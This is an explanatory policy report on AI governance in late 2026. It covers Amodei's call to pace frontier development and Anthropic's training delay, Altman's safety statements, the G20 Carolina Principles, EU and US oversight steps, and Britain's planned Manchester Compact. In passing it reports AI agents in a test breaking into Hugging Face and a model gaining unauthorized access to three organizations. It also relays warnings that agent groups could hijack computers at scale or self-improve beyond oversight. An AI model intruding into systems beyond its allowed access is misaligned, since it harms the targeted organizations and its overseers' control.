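Amodei went further after the Chapel Hill meeting, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

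Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

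On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision.

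Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China, so the delay had a real commercial cost. But it is at most an eighth of the extra year or two that he had said would greatly reduce the danger.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They wanted to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, and then to try to negotiate an international slowdown.

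Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies could build it safely if they took enough time. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the whole frontier could advance. His plan might give researchers enough time if alignment takes only another year or two. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, no American lead would be long enough, and only an agreement that includes China would work.

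Others have doubted Amodei's sincerity. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The delay is some evidence against that view, because Anthropic gave up time while its competitors were still training. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could confirm how much other work continued.

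### What Altman did after the meeting

Altman had told Axios that safety would set the pace, and OpenAI had already acted on this to some extent. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July attack, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn. In August it backed a California law that requires companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control of a model. It asked the state to also require monitoring of models during development.

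Altman's statements became firmer in September. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that people could monitor and control the model. He also wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules. In the same interview, he called the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, giving it more weight than he had in Chapel Hill two weeks earlier.

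In October Altman appeared to shift toward accepting more risk. "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening," he told Politico, in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that he would not give up those gains for a guarantee of no scams or major hacks. He still considered catastrophic risks unacceptable and said people should accept only "bounded" risks that they understood.

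This is consistent with what he told the ministers. Few people would ban cars because some drivers crash, but it is hard to know in advance which risks are bounded. OpenAI's test in July looked like a routine experiment until hundreds of agents broke into another company. Applying Altman's distinction therefore depends on the kind of testing and outside scrutiny he had asked for in Chapel Hill.

Altman told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed significantly on AI rules. He said some people thought AI so dangerous that a single laboratory should hold it and share the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic answered that its proposed rules covered only frontier models. Amodei's published proposals would let any company release a model that passed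 the tests, rather than limit AI to a single laboratory.

In September Altman also promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. That promise became harder to judge in early October, when Fortune wrote that firings of safety staff at OpenAI raised awkward questions. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so the access will be less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them. The firings alone don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns, because a company can dismiss safety staff for ordinary reasons.

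## What the ministers adopted and what governments did next

On September 2, 2026, the day Jensen Huang and Sam Altman spoke in Chapel Hill, the ministers adopted three texts on AI and other new technologies. They did not take up Huang's rule about actual harm or the safety tests that Demis Hassabis had asked for a day earlier. The texts favor innovation and light regulation, but a government could accept every clause and still adopt stricter rules for AI.

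### Three texts without legal force

The longest text is the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement. It has six parts, which the ministers called pillars:

1. policies that promote innovation
2. the use of AI in public services
3. training for workers
4. intellectual property, including copyright
5. technical standards
6. industry and supply chains

The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies expand on the first pillar with 24 aims, arranged by stage from research to everyday use. They cover new technologies in general and never mention AI by name. The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives expand on the third pillar with nine aims for teaching people to use and build AI. Companies and universities can support these aims through a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact.

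None of the three texts is binding. The ministers mostly wrote that they "aim to" or "seek to" do something, and several clauses apply only "where appropriate". They used the firmer "will" mainly for training and for public services, where they promised "practical measures to develop and procure AI technology". Their clearest commitments, to buy AI and teach people about it, suit companies that sell AI but have little to do with regulating those companies.

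### Who agreed, and why it was possible

Howard Lutnick announced that every G20 nation, including China and Russia, had endorsed the Principles, The Star reported. The texts are written on behalf of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which is consistent with South Africa's absence from the meeting. The United States has also left South Africa out of the December leaders' summit, according to Menéndez in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*.

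China's agreement did not mean that it shared the American view of AI. In the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster called American models "distorted" and accused Washington of using safety limits to control the technology. But the ministers asked very little of China. They called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing them to take part in international discussions.

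Several governments could want that clause for different reasons, so their consensus on it is weak evidence that they agree about AI. In February, Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in India that the United States rejected global governance in favor of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The clause helps Washington keep international bodies from overseeing American companies. China can use it to defend its censorship of chatbots, and the European Union its AI Act.

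### Existing rules first, new rules for gaps

The ministers put most of their advice on regulation in the third group of Principles. They advised governments to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and to use new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", without repeating protections that people already have.

Many countries already forbid lenders to discriminate. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, a government following the Principles would enforce the existing law before writing a new one on AI lending. But a rule on how AI laboratories contain their agents would fill a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

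Under these clauses, a ministry that wants a new rule has to explain why existing law falls short. This is a sensible check on duplication, but it could also become a way to delay new rules, because lawyers can nearly always find an old law that covers part of a new problem.

Another clause, however, calls for governments to update their rules when "evolving technical capabilities or operational evidence" show that the old ones no longer fit. Because the ministers listed capabilities separately from evidence gathered in use, a government could act when a model is able to break into hospital computers, even if nobody has used it to do so. On this point the Principles are closer to Dario Amodei's position than to Huang's. The clause can also justify looser rules, such as no longer requiring a human driver in an autonomous car with a good safety record.

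The ministers came closest to Huang's position in the clause on delay, where they ask governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors", which means counting what people lose while they wait. Suppose a month of testing keeps hospitals from using an AI system that would save 30 patients, but has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 1,000. On average, the delay would lead to 30 deaths and prevent 100. A regulator who followed the clause would count the 30 deaths, which regulators may well neglect, but would still order the test.

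The ministers also wrote in the Statement that the Principles should maximize the benefits of technology "while protecting our peoples from risks". A risk may never happen, so this is hard to reconcile with the strict reading of Huang's rule. But the ministers did not name any particular risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or humans losing control of AI. That week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told finance ministers from the same governments that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability, Stan reported.

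### What the executives asked for and what the ministers wrote

The speeches in Chapel Hill probably changed little in the Carolina Principles, because delegations usually settle most of a G20 text before their ministers arrive, and Bloomberg had described the principles in advance. The table shows how closely the adopted wording matches what the speakers wanted, but it does not measure their influence.

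| Speaker | Request or advice | Nearest wording in the three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Every country should build AI infrastructure | Investing in computing resources has value; no amount, date or location |
| Huang | Regulate only actual harm | No such limit; governments may respond to gaps and new capabilities |
| Huang | Don't be left behind | Consider the cost of delay, "among other factors" |
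| Altman | Countries may build data centers or rent capacity | No preference between the two |
| Altman, to Axios | Work more closely with safety institutes | Voluntary cooperation and better ways to measure AI; no mention of the institutes |
| Hassabis | Set up safety tests | Supervised trials, mainly to bring products to market sooner |
| Musk | Permit new technology by default | Exemptions from some rules during supervised trials |
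| Zuckerberg | Don't restrict open-weight models | Access to "secure and trustworthy AI models"; no mention of open weights |
| Sacks | Don't create a new AI regulator | Existing sector rules first, "where appropriate" |

Huang got much less than he had asked for. In the Objectives, the ministers affirmed "the value of investing in digital infrastructure, including connectivity, data, and computing resources". In the Principles, they supported the wide deployment of "enabling infrastructure". Indonesia could meet both aims by building a gigawatt data center, renting chips abroad or putting up mobile phone masts on its outer islands. The ministers set no target in megawatts or money, and they didn't mention data centers or electricity supply.

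The silence on data centers is consistent with the reported American plan to keep the subject out of the meeting. A simpler explanation is that technology and trade ministers don't usually run power grids or approve buildings, so they may have had little to promise.

The Statement slightly supports Altman's position that a country can rent computing power. Under the sixth pillar, the ministers sought to address "unnecessary data localization mandates", laws that force companies to keep data inside a country. Such laws are one reason to have computing power at home. If governments relaxed them, hospitals and banks could use more foreign data centers, and American cloud companies would gain customers.

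The ministers also encouraged all members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models". This could be awkward for the host, the United States, which less than three months earlier had cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. A government that loses access in future could quote the clause to American officials, who would presumably answer that the model was not secure.

The ministers adopted almost nothing that Hassabis had asked for. The Principles encourage testing, including in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials where a regulator relaxes some rules), but mostly to help products reach the market. A government could also design a sandbox to look for dangerous behavior. The word "safety" occurs once in the three texts, in a passage about using AI to compare product data between trading partners.

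### Bloomberg's report about new regulators

The Carolina Principles mention regulators once, in a clause that tells governments to engage closely with them and give them flexibility. The best-known description of the Principles, in a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, was that they called on G20 nations to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". Neither the Principles nor the Statement contains that wording or anything equivalent.

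Bloomberg may have seen an earlier draft that other delegations softened, or its reporters may have relied on how American officials described the agreement. The phrase matches the aim Washington stated before the meeting. The administration's proposed domestic AI framework also promotes innovation "without new regulatory bodies", according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI policies. But the U.S. Department of Commerce didn't claim this result in its summary of the Principles, which listed research, commercialization and trusted adoption.

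Other outlets also made the texts sound stricter. Jiji Press's *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported that the ministers had called on countries to avoid rules that would hinder innovation. The ministers' actual wording was milder, stating that "outdated or inflexible" regulation could unintentionally restrict innovation. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, described the members as relying on existing rules "rather than creating new requirements", although the Principles set out what new requirements should be for.

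The difference matters because officials may cite the agreement in arguments at home. On Bloomberg's account, a government that created a new agency to test frontier models before release would be breaking a promise made in Chapel Hill. Under the adopted wording, it could answer that no existing regulator examines general-purpose models before people use them, that the agency would fill this gap, and that each member decides its own policy. It would still have to consider the drawbacks of delay and explain why an existing agency couldn't do the testing. Britain's competition or medicines regulator would struggle to argue that it could do this work, but a telecommunications regulator with many engineers might succeed.

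Opponents of the agency can fairly reply that the ministers plainly preferred existing rules, and that creating a large new regulator would go against the spirit of the text. But diplomats often leave out a sentence because somebody refused to sign it, so it would be odd to treat the missing sentence as agreed.

### How the G20's position has changed since 2019

The G20 already had AI principles, which ministers adopted in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019 and leaders welcomed at the Osaka summit later that month. They were also non-binding, and came almost word for word from a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The first Trump administration accepted them.

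| Subject | G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Texts of September 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Governments, and those who develop or run AI | Mainly governments |
| Values | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values | "Fundamental freedoms" |
| Safety | AI should be safe in normal use and under foreseeable misuse | Protection from unnamed risks |
| Accountability | Those who develop or run AI answer for how it works | Accountable institutions when governments use AI |
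| Regulation | Adapt rules to encourage innovation and trustworthy AI | Existing rules first, new rules for gaps |
| Cost of delay | Not mentioned | One factor among others |

The older principles also recommend that governments invest in research and digital infrastructure and allow controlled experiments much like today's sandboxes. The main difference is that in 2019 governments also told developers how to behave, including that they should guard against misuse they could foresee.

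The G20 has become less specific about AI safety since 2019, even though the dangers are now more concrete. In 2019 no AI system could have broken into another company by itself. The ministers did acknowledge the 2019 principles in both the Statement and the Objectives, so a government can still cite the older wording alongside the new. But "acknowledge" is a weaker verb in diplomacy than "reaffirm", which ministers usually use when they want to renew a commitment.

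### The European Commission's questions to AI companies

The European Union signed the Chapel Hill texts while it was beginning to enforce the law that Washington most disliked. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, and would be almost $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's August revenue of about $65 billion a year.

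The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, nine days before the ministers adopted their texts, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office used Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets it ask model providers for documents and information. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, had to answer extra questions.

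Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who attended the Chapel Hill meeting, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On September 1, as the ministers began their meeting, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests had gone to dozens of companies.

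Euronews named the companies in October, reporting that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' intrusions into outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's request concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerned a recent model that had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Speaking in Dublin that week, Virkkunen confirmed the subject of the requests, saying they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", but the companies' names come from Euronews.

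Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. If the exemption applies, even the most detailed AI law of any G20 member does not cover the summer's clearest harm. The Carolina Principles would allow that member to extend its law to cover such cases.

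The Commission's requests do not conflict with the texts that Virkkunen accepted. The AI Act was already in force, so the Commission was enforcing existing law. The Principles' preference for existing law protects strict laws as well as lenient ones, and may suit the EU better than the US government intended.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, less than four weeks after the Chapel Hill meeting, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Speakers from all six companies had addressed the meeting, in person or by video. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord contained safety promises but no dates.

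On October 4, Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). So the American government set up a new AI body about a month after trying to dissuade other governments from doing the same. It could fairly reply that a task force is not a regulator. The accord carries no penalties, and the companies agreed to it voluntarily.

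The task force and the six companies met on December 3 and set the first deadlines, which cover four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

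The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the control standards are due. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules that the company didn't write. Without such rules, an AI company and its auditor could agree on an easy test. The January standards might fix this if they are specific and public. Letting auditors publish their findings would also help, since each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

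A company that misses a deadline might still face action from the FTC, which can pursue businesses that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an independent audit and never had one would run that risk, though it is a weaker threat than losing the right to release a model.

The accord is hard to reconcile with Huang's advice in Chapel Hill, though his company signed it. Huang could say that he objected only to governments requiring precautions, but the difference between required and voluntary precautions has become less clear with the White House choosing the goals and announcing the dates.

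### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it for an international agreement on AI safety. On November 30 he told a committee of senior members of parliament that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

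- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham based his warning partly on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" but stressed that they were highly uncertain. He also said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but reporting habits are unlikely to have changed enough in a few weeks to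 explain all of it.

The second and third guardrails would fit the Carolina Principles fairly easily, because few countries have laws on reporting AI incidents or checking laboratories. The third also resembles the American accord. Burnham told the committee that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which goes further than hiring an auditor. He also pointed out that "guardrails" was Trump's word, and said that using it would help governments share a vocabulary.

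His fourth guardrail may be harder to negotiate. He told the committee that developers should try to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". Taken literally, that would be a reason to restrict the most capable open-weight models. Chinese companies release such models, and Mark Zuckerberg asked the ministers not to restrict them.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos, a Greek news site summarizing reporting by Politico, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable as obstacles. It described the plan as a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain might go ahead with fewer countries. A smaller group could agree on stronger rules, but without the United States it would have little authority over most of the leading laboratories. Any reluctant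 member could also use the sovereignty clause from Chapel Hill as an excuse to stay out.

Britain will also seek international agreement in these talks before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each country. But seeking agreement first gives other governments influence over British law, since Washington or Beijing could delay it by continuing to negotiate. A domestic law on incident reporting would give Britain an example to show other countries, and it wouldn't prevent a later agreement.

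The government is moving faster on computer security. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centers under the rules for essential services and require organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, building cyber defenses that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Companies have again been more willing than governments to sign commitments on AI. By December 4, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Talks on the principles began two months earlier, after King Charles invited AI leaders and others to a meeting in Scotland. Signing placed little burden on the companies, since Britain has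 not yet passed a law to hold them to the principles.

### The leaders' summit in Miami

The Carolina Principles are due to go to the G20's leaders for formal adoption at their summit on December 14 and 15. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reported that the summit will be the first in the United States since 2009 and that local experts expected AI to be a major topic. The leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, will meet from December 10 to 12 to settle remaining disagreements, according to *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (Focal News, 2026).

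Leaders seem likely to adopt the Principles, because every delegation in Chapel Hill has already accepted the text and no country has to change a law to comply with it. Adoption would give the Principles more prestige but no legal force. The absence of some leaders matters little, because the text is already agreed. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will head Russia's delegation, according to *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026* (Волков, 2026), and he can approve the text as easily as President Vladimir Putin could.

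Anything the leaders add to the Principles could matter more than whether they adopt them. They could restore the sentence about new regulatory bodies, but the European Union would then have to accept a sentence that isn't in the September text. They could also mention loss of control or incident reporting, which would help Burnham. The program gives few clues, although *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), Global Governance Media's collection of articles by leaders and researchers, has a promise of support for "super intelligence", or AI, on its cover.

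Burnham has said the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the summit. If it does, leaders will be able to read Britain's proposals for 2027 in the same week they are asked to approve America's September principles.
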